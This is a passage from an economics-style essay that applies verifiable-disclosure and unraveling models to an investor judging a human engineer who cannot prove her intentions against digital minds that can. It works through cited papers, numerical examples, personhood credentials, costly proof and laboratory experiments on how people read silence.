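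Jiang describes a comparable outcome in which a hedge fund manager never shows any past returns and an investor relies on his prior beliefs. The manager stays silent because the investor would take any returns he saw as a sign that the manager had cut out worse ones. Jiang rules out such outcomes by assuming that senders show their evidence whenever they have no better option. If good senders in the venture followed that rule, they would attach their proofs even though they didn't need to. Below 4/9, the investor would then refuse senders without proofs.

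The rule causes a problem if the worst senders who have proof also follow it. A mind worth 0.2 will be refused whether or not it shows its proof, so it loses nothing by disclosing. But if all such minds disclosed, only senders without proof would stay silent, and the investor would start accepting silence. Bad senders would then have a reason to hide their proof again. The investor therefore keeps refusing silent senders only if enough bad senders stay silent even when they would lose nothing by disclosing.

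Which equilibrium arises matters a great deal to the engineer, and the investor's interests conflict with hers. If his gain from a partner is x minus 0.4, then at q = 0.25 he gains 12 units by accepting all 120 silent applicants, but 16.2 units by accepting only the 54 who prove that they are good enough. He therefore has good reason to ask for proof, and the applicants who can give it lose nothing by doing so.

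Courts face a similar problem of several possible outcomes, and *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) shows how a rule can settle which one occurs. In its example, a patient with limited evidence sues a doctor. If the court presumes that a silent doctor was negligent, a careful doctor will produce any records that would clear them, so silence does suggest negligence. If the court instead dismisses cases built on limited evidence, the doctor has no reason to go to the trouble of producing records, so silence suggests very little. Either expectation proves correct when everyone acts on it, and a law that assigns the burden of proof settles which one they act on.

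### A human who knows her own intentions

The engineer, unlike Dye's uninformed manager, knows her own intentions, but this does not change the calculation of t. An unable sender stays silent whatever its x, so the unable senders in the silent group are good and bad in the usual proportions, and only their average enters the equation. The engineer's knowledge could affect t only by changing what she does.

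It might, for example, change whether she applies at all. Suppose humans worth more than 0.8 know their own value and have better offers elsewhere, so 6 of the 30 unable applicants withdraw. The remaining 24 average 0.4. Solving the equation again gives a silence value of 0.27 instead of 0.33, and 24 able senders now withhold. Humans a little below 0.8 might then find other offers better too, and their departure would lower the value again. A manager who did not know his own x could not withdraw selectively. Bertomeu and colleagues show that George Akerlof's 1970 model of such markets, in which owners of good assets may refuse to sell at an average price, is a special case of their disclosure theory.

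Her knowledge would also matter if she could back her word with something she would lose by cheating, since people who intended to cheat would be less willing to offer it. In the model, though, she can only show a proof or stay silent, and her letter counts as silence.

Another difference from the standard version of the model may matter more. In that version, chance decides which managers have information, so the uninformed are on average as good as everyone else. In the venture, applicants may be unable to provide proof because they are human or have an opaque architecture, and neither trait is assigned at random. These applicants could be better or worse on average than those with proof, and the investor may have views about which.

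### How much a better average helps

Suppose humans have an excellent record in ventures of this kind, so that μ is 0.6 instead of 0.5, while digital minds remain evenly spread. At q = 0.25, the value of silence rises from 0.33 to 0.38, so the engineer gains only about half of the improvement in her group's average. The other half is lost because silence becomes more attractive to able senders with something to hide, and more of them stay silent. Her penalty, the gap between her group's average and the value of silence, therefore grows from 0.17 to 0.22.

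Silence would be penalized even if every sender unable to offer proof were a perfect partner, worth 1. It would be worth only 0.55 at q = 0.25 and 0.13 at q = 0.01, hardly more than the 0.09 it is worth when the unable are merely average. When almost all other senders can offer proof, those who can't do little for themselves by behaving well, as long as the receiver can't see who they are.

Silence is also worth more when most of the digital minds able to prove their intentions are trustworthy, because few of them have anything to hide. Suppose higher values of x become steadily more common among these able senders, rather than evenly spread, so that F(x) = x² and their average is two thirds. With μ back at 0.5 and q at 0.25, silence is worth 0.42. The engineer's letter is therefore worth more when her rivals are better, even though she compares badly with those who show their proofs.

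The penalty also depends on how much senders differ. Smith shows that stretching or shifting the distribution doesn't change the probability of disclosure, because the cutoff moves with it. If all senders lay between 0.4 and 0.6, the value of silence at q = 0.25 would be 0.47, and the penalty would be 0.03 instead of 0.17. A missing proof hurts the engineer most in work where a bad partner could do far more damage than an average one.

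### When the receiver expects more evidence

The engineer's standing depends on the investor's estimate of q, which may be wrong. If 25% of applicants are unable but the investor thinks only 4% are, he will value silence at 0.17 instead of the correct 0.33. Gains and losses then no longer balance within the silent group. The 30 unable applicants lose 10 units, while the 15 who withhold gain only 1.25. If the investor pays silent applicants what he thinks they are worth, he keeps the remaining 8.75 units without realising it.

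Gietzmann and Ostaszewski observe that the price of a silent firm reveals how likely the market thinks it is that the firm is informed. An investor's offer to a silent applicant reveals his belief in the same way. If senders are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with μ at 0.5, and he values a silent applicant at t, then the implied q, the probability that an applicant is unable to provide evidence, is the square of t/(1 − t). An investor who reasons correctly and values a silent applicant at 0.25 must therefore think that one applicant in nine is unable to provide evidence.

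Jung and Kwon found that a higher chance of evidence lowers the value of silence. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, extends the result to senders who may hold many pieces of evidence and show only some of them. A digital applicant might have an attestation of its code, a record of 300 simulated runs and an auditor's report on its internal activity. If it shows only the attestation, the investor has to ask whether the other two exist. A mind that has only an attestation is then in much the same position as the engineer, except that it has one piece of evidence to show.

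Rappoport's condition compares pairs of senders in which one, a, could pass for the other, b, by withholding evidence. A belief f involves more evidence than a belief g if, for every such pair, the probability of a relative to b is at least as high under f as under g, or f(a)g(b) ≥ f(b)g(a). In that case, no sender gets a better response from a receiver who believes f than from one who believes g, whatever the receiver's preferences are. The result applies to the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. Rappoport also proves that no weaker condition would guarantee this result.

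Expecting more proofs on average does not necessarily make the investor harsher on every applicant. Suppose he thinks 40% of applicants have no proof, 30% have one and 30% have two, then revises these figures to 20%, 50% and 30%. He now expects more evidence overall, but an applicant who shows one proof is less likely to be hiding a second and may get a better response than before. An applicant with nothing to show has more reason to worry.

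Criminal trials may be a real example. Rappoport cites work by Shelton, Kim and Barak, who found that jurors who knew more about forensic science were less likely to convict on the same evidence, a pattern known as the "CSI effect". Jurors who expect a prosecutor to have DNA results may wonder why they are missing. The finding fits the theory, although well-informed jurors might also be harder to convince for other reasons.

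By contrast, Rappoport shows that a strategic sender does better when the receiver thinks it more likely that the sender always reveals everything. Suppose half of the 90 able applicants in the venture would publish even a bad result as a matter of principle. Silence would then be worth 0.39 instead of 0.33, because only the other half would ever hide anything. The engineer would therefore benefit from the honesty of digital minds unconnected to her.

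Rappoport's theorem assumes that the receiver chooses from a continuous range of responses, so it doesn't directly cover the yes-or-no decision, although the 4/9 example suggests the same result. The theorem also holds the sender's real evidence fixed and changes only what the receiver believes about it. If evidence really becomes more common, senders as a whole may gain. A mind worth 0.9 is rated 0.33 when it can't prove its worth, and 0.9 once it can.

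Being thought short of evidence can even be an advantage in a dispute. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studies an arbitrator who must decide how much a defendant owes a plaintiff, using only the verifiable evidence that the two choose to submit. Since neither side can prove how much it knows, the unraveling argument does not apply. Shin derives a simple rule for the arbitrator and shows how it should change with the quality of each side's information.

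An example with invented numbers shows why it should. Suppose somebody has leaked the venture's designs, and the culprit is equally likely to be the engineer or her digital partner. The digital partner has a 90% chance of holding records that show who did it, and the engineer has a 10% chance. Each will produce those records only if they incriminate the other. In 200 such disputes, the digital partner is guilty in 100, and neither side produces anything in 90 of those because the engineer rarely has records. The engineer is guilty in the other 100, but both sides stay silent in only 10 of them because the digital partner usually has the records to expose her. The digital partner is therefore guilty in 90 of the 100 disputes where neither side produces evidence, so the arbitrator should conclude from their silence that there is a 90% chance it is guilty.

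The engineer is protected here because the arbitrator knows she was unlikely to have records. If he thought both sides were equally likely to have them, he would learn nothing from their shared silence, and the odds would stay at 50%.

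## Deciding whether inability is recognisable, faked or chosen

An investor who can see which applicants are human doesn't have to group the engineer with digital minds that are hiding something. If he also knows that no human can prove an intention, he learns nothing about her from the missing proof and can value her at the average for humans. This stops working if digital minds can pass as human, or if applicants can choose whether they are able to prove anything.

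### What recognition cannot fix

Suppose the 30 unable applicants in the earlier example are all recognisably human, and the other 90 are digital minds that can prove their x for free. Silence from a human is then worth 0.5 instead of 0.33. A silent digital mind can no longer be mistaken for an applicant who is unable to prove its x, so unraveling continues until silence from a digital mind is worth zero.

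The q that matters to the engineer is the share who can't prove their x among the applicants the investor can't tell apart from her. The same goes for an opaque digital mind. Suppose the investor recognises an old architecture that outsiders usually can't read, but one in ten minds built on it comes from a developer with a tool that can. Within that group q is 0.9, so silence is worth 0.49, however many applicants outside the group can prove their x.

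Recognition removes the penalty, but the investor still can't tell a good human from a bad one. Suppose he accepts only applicants whose expected trustworthiness is at least 0.7. Digital minds above 0.7 prove it, so 27 of the 90 (30%) get in. Every human's expected trustworthiness is 0.5, so none get in, although 9 of the 30 are above 0.7. The investor isn't being unfair by his own standard, because those nine average 0.15 above his minimum, but to get them he would have to accept all 30 humans, who average 0.2 below it.

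With a bar of 0.4, the group average favours the humans. All 30 get in, including 12 who fall short, while 36 digital minds fail. So even if nobody treats human silence as suspicious, humans could easily find ordinary work and still have no chance at the most selective positions.

A shortage of places has the same effect as a high bar. Of the 90 digital minds, 45 can prove that they are worth more than 0.5, so a venture with 45 places or fewer would fill them all with digital minds. With 900 digital applicants, 450 would rank ahead of every human.

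Judging humans as a group also gives each of them little reason to improve. If the engineer raised her x from 0.5 to 0.8, she would gain only 0.01, because that is how much the average of the 30 humans would rise. A digital mind that did the same could prove it and gain the full 0.3.

### When a digital mind can pass as human

Now suppose that humans are 30% of applicants and any digital mind can pass as human. Digital minds with a low x then have an excuse for showing no proof, so the value of a silent applicant who appears human falls from 0.50 to about 0.35. Among 100 applicants, about 25 digital minds would pose as human alongside the 30 real humans. These 25 all have an x below 0.35, with an average of 0.18, while those with a higher x do better by proving it.

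The investor can help the engineer even by catching only some impostors. If only half of the digital minds could pass as human, silence would be worth 0.40, and if only one in ten could, it would be worth 0.47.

Making imitation harder helps less than one might expect. Suppose a digital mind loses 0.2 by acquiring a convincing human identity. The number of impostors falls from 25 to about 13, but silence is worth only 0.38. The loss deters the minds with the least to gain from posing as human, which are the best of the impostors. The worst impostors, which lower the average most, still benefit from posing. Deterring them all would require a loss of 0.5.

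In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a way for people to show online that they are human without revealing who they are. By "person" they mean a human being, and they take no view on whether future AI systems should count as moral or legal persons. A trusted issuer would give each person a digital credential. For example, a state could offer one to everyone with a tax number. The holder's device would use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid credential, without showing which one.

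When the paper appeared, AI systems could not pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, and the scheme relies on both limits. The issuer would include an offline step, such as asking people to appear in person or checking a physical document, and cryptography would then prevent forgery. Tests such as CAPTCHAs, by contrast, use on-screen tasks that capable AI can also do. The offline step would also fail if digital minds could one day control human-looking bodies.

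Adler and colleagues require an issuer to give each person at most one credential. They also require the holder to appear under a different pseudonym at each service, so that nobody can connect her activities, even if the services and the issuer work together. A forum could then ban someone and stop her from coming back under a new name without learning who she was.

In the venture, a credential would establish only that the engineer is human. It would not measure her x, and the investor would still have to know that humans cannot prove their intentions. A person could also lend her credential to a digital mind, although the limit of one per person would make it hard to collect many. If 30 humans applied along with five digital minds using borrowed credentials, and those five averaged 0.1, silence from a credential holder would be worth 0.44.

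The privacy that suits a forum may be a drawback in a two-year partnership. If nobody can link the engineer's pseudonyms, the investor can't find out how she treated earlier partners, so the engineer might prefer to give her name.

### Certificates that reach only some of the unable

Some humans would have no credential, because they lack the documents or distrust the issuer. Adler and colleagues count unequal access among the main risks of their proposal. People without a credential can be worse off than if credentials did not exist.

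In the earlier case, 30 of 120 applicants are unable, the investor can't see which, and silence is worth 0.33. If 60% of the unable, or 18 applicants, obtain a certificate of inability that nobody can fake, the investor values them at 0.50. The silent group then contains only the other 12 and the digital minds that are withholding, so the value of silence falls to about 0.26.

| Share of the unable with a certificate | Value with a certificate | Value without one | Total loss of the unable |
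|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.33 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.0 |

Each new certificate reduces the total loss among the unable but increases the loss for each person who still lacks one. At 90% coverage, the three people left out have less than half the standing they had when nobody could certify anything. If they are the people with the fewest documents or the least money, the scheme will have hurt those who were probably already worst off.

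A certificate of inability is harder to design for an opaque digital mind than for a human, since many digital minds do hold evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows one way a sender could prove that it is hiding nothing. The sender runs a public test, then may run more in private and show only the results it likes. If the receiver knows that the sender can run at most three private tests, the sender can run three uninformative ones and show all the results, which proves that it had no capacity left for a hidden test.

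The investor could use this idea by letting digital applicants run their tests only on a machine that counts each one. If he didn't know how many tests they could run, three results would not rule out a hidden fourth. Dai and colleagues compare this with drug companies, which may conceal trials they ran after a drug was approved, so doctors discount even the good results.

The suspicion does no harm when the sender could not benefit from another test. In their example, the sender gets 0, 2 or 3, depending on whether the receiver puts the chance of a good state below one third, between one third and two thirds, or higher. At one half, the sender gets 2 and is tempted to run another test and show the result only if it is good. At three quarters, it already gets 3, so it has no reason to run another. Similarly, the investor can more easily believe that a mind has nothing else to show when he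 is already offering it his best terms.

### When the investor sometimes discovers hidden evidence

Even without certificates, the investor may occasionally learn that a silent applicant has a proof. For example, an auditor might mention having examined that mind. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (Dye, 1998) found that firms disclose more when investors are more likely to learn that they hold information. *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?* (Ebert and Schneider, 2017) uses a simpler model to explain why. A firm that investors catch withholding gets a low price, which encourages disclosure. But investors also become less suspicious of the silent firms they haven't caught, which makes silence more attractive to a firm that expects to escape notice. In most cases the first effect is stronger.

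Both effects help the engineer. Suppose that 25% of applicants are unable and the investor catches half of the minds that withhold a proof. He learns that they have one, but not what it shows. Digital minds now withhold only if they are worth less than 0.26, instead of 0.33. The investor values those he catches at 0.13 and a silent applicant he has not caught at 0.40, up from 0.33.

Ebert and Schneider then change one assumption, so that investors who discover hidden information also learn its content. Firms disclose less as a result, because a firm that tries to hide bad news gets its true value at worst and so loses nothing by trying. In the venture, digital minds worth up to 0.39 would withhold, but the investor would find out what half of them were hiding, and the engineer's silence would be worth 0.39. The engineer does about as well under either assumption, although the digital minds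 behave quite differently.

The model assumes that investors never wrongly suspect a firm of holding information. If an investor trusted a check that sometimes wrongly classed humans as withholding, a misclassified human would get 0.13 instead of 0.40.

In Dye's model, investors bid for the firm in an auction, and each bidder has to worry that he will win only because better-informed rivals bid less. As a result, increasing the chance that each investor is informed lowers the firm's expected price when that chance is small and raises the price when the chance is large.

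Catching more senders can also reduce disclosure if the law makes them pay damages. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) studies a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The more likely the buyers are to catch him, the less often he discloses. One possible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent.

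### When proof has a price

The line between unable and withholding senders is less clear when proof is possible but costly. Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) modelled senders who all face the same known disclosure cost, k. The cutoff for proving x is then t + k, where t is the silence value.

If x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average value of the silent senders is half the cutoff. The cutoff is t + k, so t = (t + k)/2, which gives t = k. Silence is therefore worth k, and senders worth more than 2k prove their value.

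| Cost of proof, k | Senders who prove x | Silence value, t | Spent on proof, per sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0 | All | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a reliable brain scan becomes available, and its full cost to a human, including lost privacy, falls from 0.5 to 0.2. At a cost of 0.5, no human gains by taking the scan, so the investor values them all at 0.5. At a cost of 0.2, humans worth more than 0.4 take it, and the investor values those who stay silent at only 0.2.

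Most humans would be worse off. Someone worth 0.6 would take the scan and keep 0.4 after paying for it, less than the 0.5 she had when nobody took it. Only humans worth more than 0.7 would gain. Humans would lose 0.12 each on average, exactly what they spend on scans, because the investor's estimates are right on average with or without them. The average loss is greatest when k is 0.25. If scans became free, the average human would be back at 0.5, but those worth least would lose everything they had gained from being hard to read.

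Cheaper scans look better if the investor has a bar of 0.7, because no human gets in without them. They let the 30% of humans who are good enough get in, as long as a place is worth more to those humans than the scan costs.

The engineer already knows her intentions, so her only cost would be convincing someone else of them. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) make a similar distinction for new drugs, attributing a substantial part of the cost of certification to disclosing a drug's quality rather than learning it. A developer that didn't yet know what its digital mind intended would have to pay both to find out and to convince others.

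Silence is worth more when some senders are unable to prove their x and the rest must give something up to do so than when only one of these obstacles exists. With 25% unable and k at 0.2 for everyone else, silence is worth 0.36. It would be worth 0.33 if k were zero for the others, and 0.20 if everyone could prove their x with k at 0.2. The engineer therefore gains a little when digital minds must give something up to prove their x, because some decent ones stay silent with her.

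Bertomeu and colleagues show that everyone may disclose even when disclosure has a cost, contrary to what economists have often assumed. In one of their examples, x has no lower limit and very bad values are fairly common, so the senders below any cutoff average at least 1 less than the cutoff. A sender at the cutoff would rather pay any cost below 1 than accept that average, so the cutoff keeps falling until everyone discloses. In the even distribution, the gap shrinks as the cutoff falls, until paying is no longer worthwhile. So in a venture where the worst partners could do almost unlimited damage, silent applicants who could have bought a proof might have no protection, even if the proof was expensive.

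### Choosing to be unreadable

The engineer did not choose to be human, but developers can choose whether to build minds that outsiders can read. What the investor should infer from an opaque design depends on what the developer knew when choosing it.

Suppose a developer decides whether to make a mind readable before learning its x, and the investor can see that decision. An opaque mind gets 0.5, while a readable one gets its own x, which is also 0.5 on average. If readability costs anything, the developer will leave the mind opaque, and the investor has no reason to judge the mind worse for it.

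Now suppose, as in the table above, that a finished mind already knows its x and could convert to a readable architecture for 0.2. Minds worth more than 0.4 convert, so those that stay opaque are worth 0.2 on average. Two otherwise identical opaque minds could therefore deserve different estimates if one of them turned down a chance to prove what it knew.

A threshold changes the developer's choice between an opaque and a readable mind. If the investor requires 0.7, an opaque mind is certain to fail and a readable one has a 30% chance of passing. If the investor requires 0.4, an opaque mind is certain to pass and a readable one has only a 60% chance. Developers would therefore have most reason to build readable minds for the most selective partners.

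If uploading ever became possible, staying biological would become a choice too. People would make that choice after learning their own intentions, so refusing to upload would invite suspicion. But someone might refuse because she doubts that the upload would still be her, and as long as many people refuse for such reasons, the investor should infer little from a refusal. An upload might also be as hard to read as the brain it copied, so proving someone's intentions would require reading the upload as well as making it.

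A choice made in ignorance protects a mind only if the investor can see the choice. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who doesn't know the quality of an asset and privately chooses how to test it. If buyers could see her choice even when she stayed silent, she would gain nothing on average from any test, so she would refuse to pay for one. If they can see it only when she shows a result, she has a reason to test in secret.

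In the venture, suppose a test that reveals x costs 0.1 and the investor expects nobody to take it, so silence is worth 0.5. A mind that secretly takes the test has an even chance of finding that it is worth more than 0.5. If it is, it shows the result, which averages 0.75. Otherwise it stays silent and gets 0.5. Its average is 0.625, or 0.525 after paying for the test, which is more than the 0.5 it would get without testing. Every mind can work this out, and so can the investor, who comes to expect tests. Silence then becomes worthless, and every mind has to take the test. Each ends up with 0.4 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would have had if the investor could see that no mind had been tested.

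DeMarzo and colleagues call the general result the minimum principle: the seller chooses the test and disclosure rule that make silence worth the least. In one of their examples, an asset is equally likely to be good or bad, and sellers have different private costs of testing, which average 0.2. About 47% of sellers take the test and receive an average price of 0.57, while those who show nothing get 0.44. If nobody tested, every seller would get 0.5. Sellers who can test for less than about 0.07 do better than that. Those with costs between 0.07 and 0.13 do worse, but they still test because they would lose even more by staying silent. Cheap testing therefore benefits the sellers who have it at the expense of those who don't, even when their assets are equally good.

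A duty to disclose can make ignorance believable. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds that a seller will decline to test a product only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller tested the product and hid a bad result. If the law makes sellers reveal whatever they know, buyers can take silence to mean that the seller didn't test it. Shavell (1994) studied sellers who must pay to acquire information.

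Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, finds that senders who learn in private influence the receiver by choosing to learn only part of the truth, rather than by deceiving him. Suppose a mind is equally likely to be loyal or disloyal, doesn't know which, and needs the investor to put the chance of loyalty at 70% or more. A test that revealed everything would persuade the investor half of the time. But a test that passed every loyal mind and three in seven disloyal ones would persuade him about 71% of the time, because a mind that passed would have exactly a 70% chance of being loyal. Escudé shows that the receiver does best when the sender can verify only conclusive good news, because the sender then has a reason to learn everything.

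The investor should therefore check what a digital applicant's proof establishes, since the applicant may have chosen an easy test. DeMarzo and colleagues expect sellers to choose simple pass/fail tests that are too easy. A seller gains nothing by making a result more precise if she would have shown it anyway.

### People who could prove something but refuse

Some digital minds may refuse inspection on principle, whatever it would show. They could prove their x, but their silence has no more to do with bad intentions than the engineer's does. In the model of Bertomeu and colleagues, a mind that would refuse at any price effectively has the same infinite disclosure cost as the engineer. The investor values silence at the average x of all senders whose x is less than t plus their own disclosure cost, and that group always includes both the mind and the engineer.

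Suppose that 30 of the 90 digital minds refuse on principle. Half of all applicants would now stay silent whatever their x, and silence would be worth 0.41 instead of 0.33. These refusals protect the engineer, who gains 0.08, but a refuser worth 0.9 gives up 0.49. If those 30 would instead give up their privacy for a gain of 0.3, the good ones would disclose and silence would be worth only 0.36, because each mind that gives in makes silence worth less for the rest.

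This protection depends on principled refusers being as trustworthy as everyone else. If the 30 averaged 0.3 instead of 0.5, silence would be worth 0.34, hardly more than if they had all been willing to provide proof. The investor needs to know whether a silent mind's reason for silence is connected with its x, not whether it is unable or unwilling. The random-cost model allows for this, because a sender's cost can depend on its value.

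When disclosure costs vary, the same facts can support more than one value of silence. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example with a fixed cost of 3 and senders drawn from two groups, one more valuable than the other. Silence could be worth about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8, depending on whom the receiver expects to stay silent. At 2.9, he expects hardly anyone from the better group to stay silent, and most of them disclose because he values silence so little. At 5.8, he expects silence from both groups, and many of the better senders do stay silent.

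They argue for the highest equilibrium value of silence. Silent senders could ask the receiver to interpret their silence more favourably, and he could believe them because exactly the senders who would benefit would ask. This suggests that the engineer may sometimes be able to persuade an investor to judge silence less harshly. That isn't possible in the simple case where proof is either free or impossible, because silence then has only one equilibrium value.

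Bertomeu and colleagues also estimated disclosure costs from 19,060 yearly observations of whether managers forecast their firms' earnings. They measured costs in standard deviations of the gap between a firm's earnings and what analysts expected. Costs averaged 1.77 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 4. At that spread, roughly a third of firms would benefit from disclosing even apart from the effect on their share price. This helps explain why managers often publish bad news, which they would never do if they all faced the same fixed cost or were just sometimes uninformed.

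The estimated penalty for silence was small, at 0.11 on that scale, or about 0.17 standard deviations of what managers expected. The comparable figure for the 120 applicants is 0.58. If digital minds turn out to have reasons for silence as varied as managers' reasons, the engineer may lose much less than she would if every mind could prove its x for free. The estimates assume that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news. Without that assumption, the data fit many levels of cost.

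## Checking the predictions against experiments and human cases

So far we have assumed that the investor values silence correctly, given his beliefs about the applicants. Real people may be more trusting or more suspicious. Economists have studied this in laboratories since the late 1980s, usually by paying volunteers to play sellers who hold evidence and buyers who must value a silent seller's goods. Other researchers have studied laws that gave evidence to job applicants or took it away.

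### When the seller might have nothing to show

The experiments most relevant to the engineer are the few in which a silent seller may have no evidence. *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown* (King and Wallin, 1991) reports markets of this kind, and *Does manager voluntarily disclose private information?* (Ueeda, 2001) describes their design. An asset was equally likely to be worth 15, 25, 35 and so on up to 85, and the chance that the seller didn't learn its value was 0, 10% or 30%. Buyers could not tell whether a silent seller was ignorant or hiding something.

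Applying the equation for the value of silence to these numbers gives the following predictions.

| Chance that the seller has no information | Values that an informed seller should hide | Predicted value of silence | Penalty for an uninformed seller, whose asset averages 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most 15 | 15 | – |
| 10% | 15 and 25 | 29 | 21 |
| 30% | 15, 25 and 35 | 38 | 12 |

As predicted, the sellers in King and Wallin's experiment hid a wider range of values when they were more likely to be uninformed, but their behaviour didn't match the theory's exact predictions. Even when everyone knew that the sellers had the information, they disclosed nothing in 8 of 34 cases, about twice as many as expected if only those with the worst asset had kept quiet.

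*Information management and valuation* (Dickhaut, Ledyard and colleagues, 2003) added sellers who knew only part of the truth and messages that revealed only part of it. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes the results of both experiments as broadly in line with the theory.

A third experiment shows people hiding news that would hurt them when their silence could also mean they know nothing. In *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists* (Jansen and Pollak, 2014), subjects played two competing firms, each of which might or might not learn whether demand was high or low. A firm could prove what it had learned but could not prove that it had learned nothing. When firms chose how much to produce, each wanted its rival to expect low demand and produce less. When they chose prices, each wanted its rival to expect high demand and charge more. Subjects disclosed low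 demand more often when choosing quantities and high demand more often when choosing prices.

The digital minds in the venture could be expected to do the same. But Jansen and Pollak's silent firms were not trying to look trustworthy, and their rivals were not deciding whether to rely on them. The three experiments give good reason to think that silence is worth more when inability is more common. They are weaker evidence about how large the penalty for silence would be, because the results in King and Wallin's markets did not match the exact predictions.

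### How receivers misjudge silence

A simpler experiment measured the receivers' mistakes more closely. For *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) recruited 324 people, mostly undergraduates, and matched them anonymously in pairs for 45 rounds. In each round a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to the sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number.

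Receivers earned 110 points for a correct guess, 90 for a guess that was off by one, and 57 for a guess that was off by two. The sender's points depended only on the guess and rose from about −29 for a guess of 1 to 110 for a guess of 5. Participants earned $26.60 on average. Every sender had evidence and every receiver knew it, so receivers should have guessed 1 when the sender stayed silent.

Some subjects received no feedback between rounds, while others learned the true number after each round, even if the sender had stayed silent. Roles were either fixed or reassigned at random before each round.

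| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 2 who reported it | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed below the overall average of 3, but not low enough. Without feedback, their guesses were about half a point too high, and receivers in fixed roles were still making the same mistake in the last 15 rounds. With feedback, the error had almost disappeared by then.

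Receivers made this mistake partly because they misjudged how often senders reported their numbers. After the last round, receivers without feedback guessed that about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when the true figure was over 40%. They also underestimated how often senders reported 3s, so they thought silent senders had decent numbers more often than they did. Senders predicted receivers' guesses more accurately. In the fixed-role treatment, they expected an average guess of 2.27 after silence, and the true average was 2.24. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task may be harder because receivers have to think about what senders would have done with numbers the receivers haven't seen.

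Paying people more to get it right made little difference. When Jin and colleagues had some subjects repeat an earlier choice for ten times the points, the receivers still lost about 9% of what they could have earned, compared with about 11% before. Showing subjects how often senders in their session had reported each number didn't help either, and only direct, repeated correction worked.

Talking it over doesn't seem to help either. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, adapted the game so that each sender faced two receivers. In one treatment, the receivers could chat for up to a minute before guessing. In another, the sender became a restaurant owner and the number the restaurant's hygiene rating, which should have made the reason for hiding a low number more obvious. Neither change made receivers noticeably more sceptical. In their experiment, senders with middling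 numbers would also have earned more by disclosing more often, whereas Jin and colleagues' senders chose well given how receivers behaved.

Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was and found a large split that averages hide. Most receivers came close to either reading silence correctly or treating it as uninformative. The engineer's prospects may therefore depend a good deal on which kind of receiver she meets.

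### What the error does to the penalty

In the fixed-role treatment, the receivers' average guess was about 40% of the way from the true average of the silent senders to the average of all senders. If the investor makes the same error, he values silent applicants at 0.6 times their true average plus 0.4 times the overall average of 0.5. The digital minds know this, so each withholds its proof whenever its own value is below his estimate.

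| Share unable, q | Penalty if the investor reasons correctly | Penalty if he makes the laboratory error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The error protects the engineer most when she is one of very few applicants without a proof, in which case it halves her penalty. The investor bears the loss from this protection. With 120 applicants and q at 0.25, the investor would overvalue the silent group by about 4.3 units. A little under half of this would go to the 30 applicants who can't prove anything, and the rest to digital minds with something to hide.

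It's hard to say how long such an error would last in the venture. Each partnership takes two years, so an investor would need decades to get the 45 rounds the students had. Jin and colleagues expect naive inferences to persist where people buy rarely, as with houses and cars. A firm that placed thousands of partners a year and recorded how each partnership turned out could learn much faster, and the engineer would then face nearly the full penalty.

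Experience may also correct too much trust better than too much suspicion. An investor who trusts silent applicants too much will find out when they disappoint him, but one who turns them all away never sees how they would have behaved. The laboratory receivers didn't have this problem, because they got feedback on every round, whatever they had guessed.

Markets with competing buyers tend to come closer to the theory. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, studied sellers who could let buyers bid without seeing the goods. Buyers eventually learned to "assume the worst" about such goods. Competition doesn't guarantee this result, because the highest bid wins and one trusting buyer can keep the price of undisclosed goods high. Ueeda reports an experiment by Chow and colleagues, with 201 possible values, in which sellers who could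 disclose for free stayed silent 41.7% of the time even in late rounds. Some buyers had kept bidding high for undisclosed goods. Jin and colleagues add that auctions introduce their own biases, which make it harder to infer buyers' beliefs from prices. The same caution applies to King and Wallin's markets and to those of Dickhaut and colleagues.

Ueeda's experiment also tested something like the engineer's letter. In half of his 16 markets, sellers could not lie about a value, and they usually disclosed it, even when it was the worst possible. In the other half, sellers could claim anything and generally exaggerated, and buyers discounted their claims. People can evidently be quick to suspect a boast even if they are slow to suspect silence. The engineer may therefore gain less from the naivety seen in experiments if she sends a glowing letter than if she says nothing about her intentions.

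### Partial and selected evidence

A real applicant is rarely silent about everything. The engineer could prove her qualifications while leaving her intentions unproven, and seeing proof of one might help a receiver notice that proof of the other is missing.

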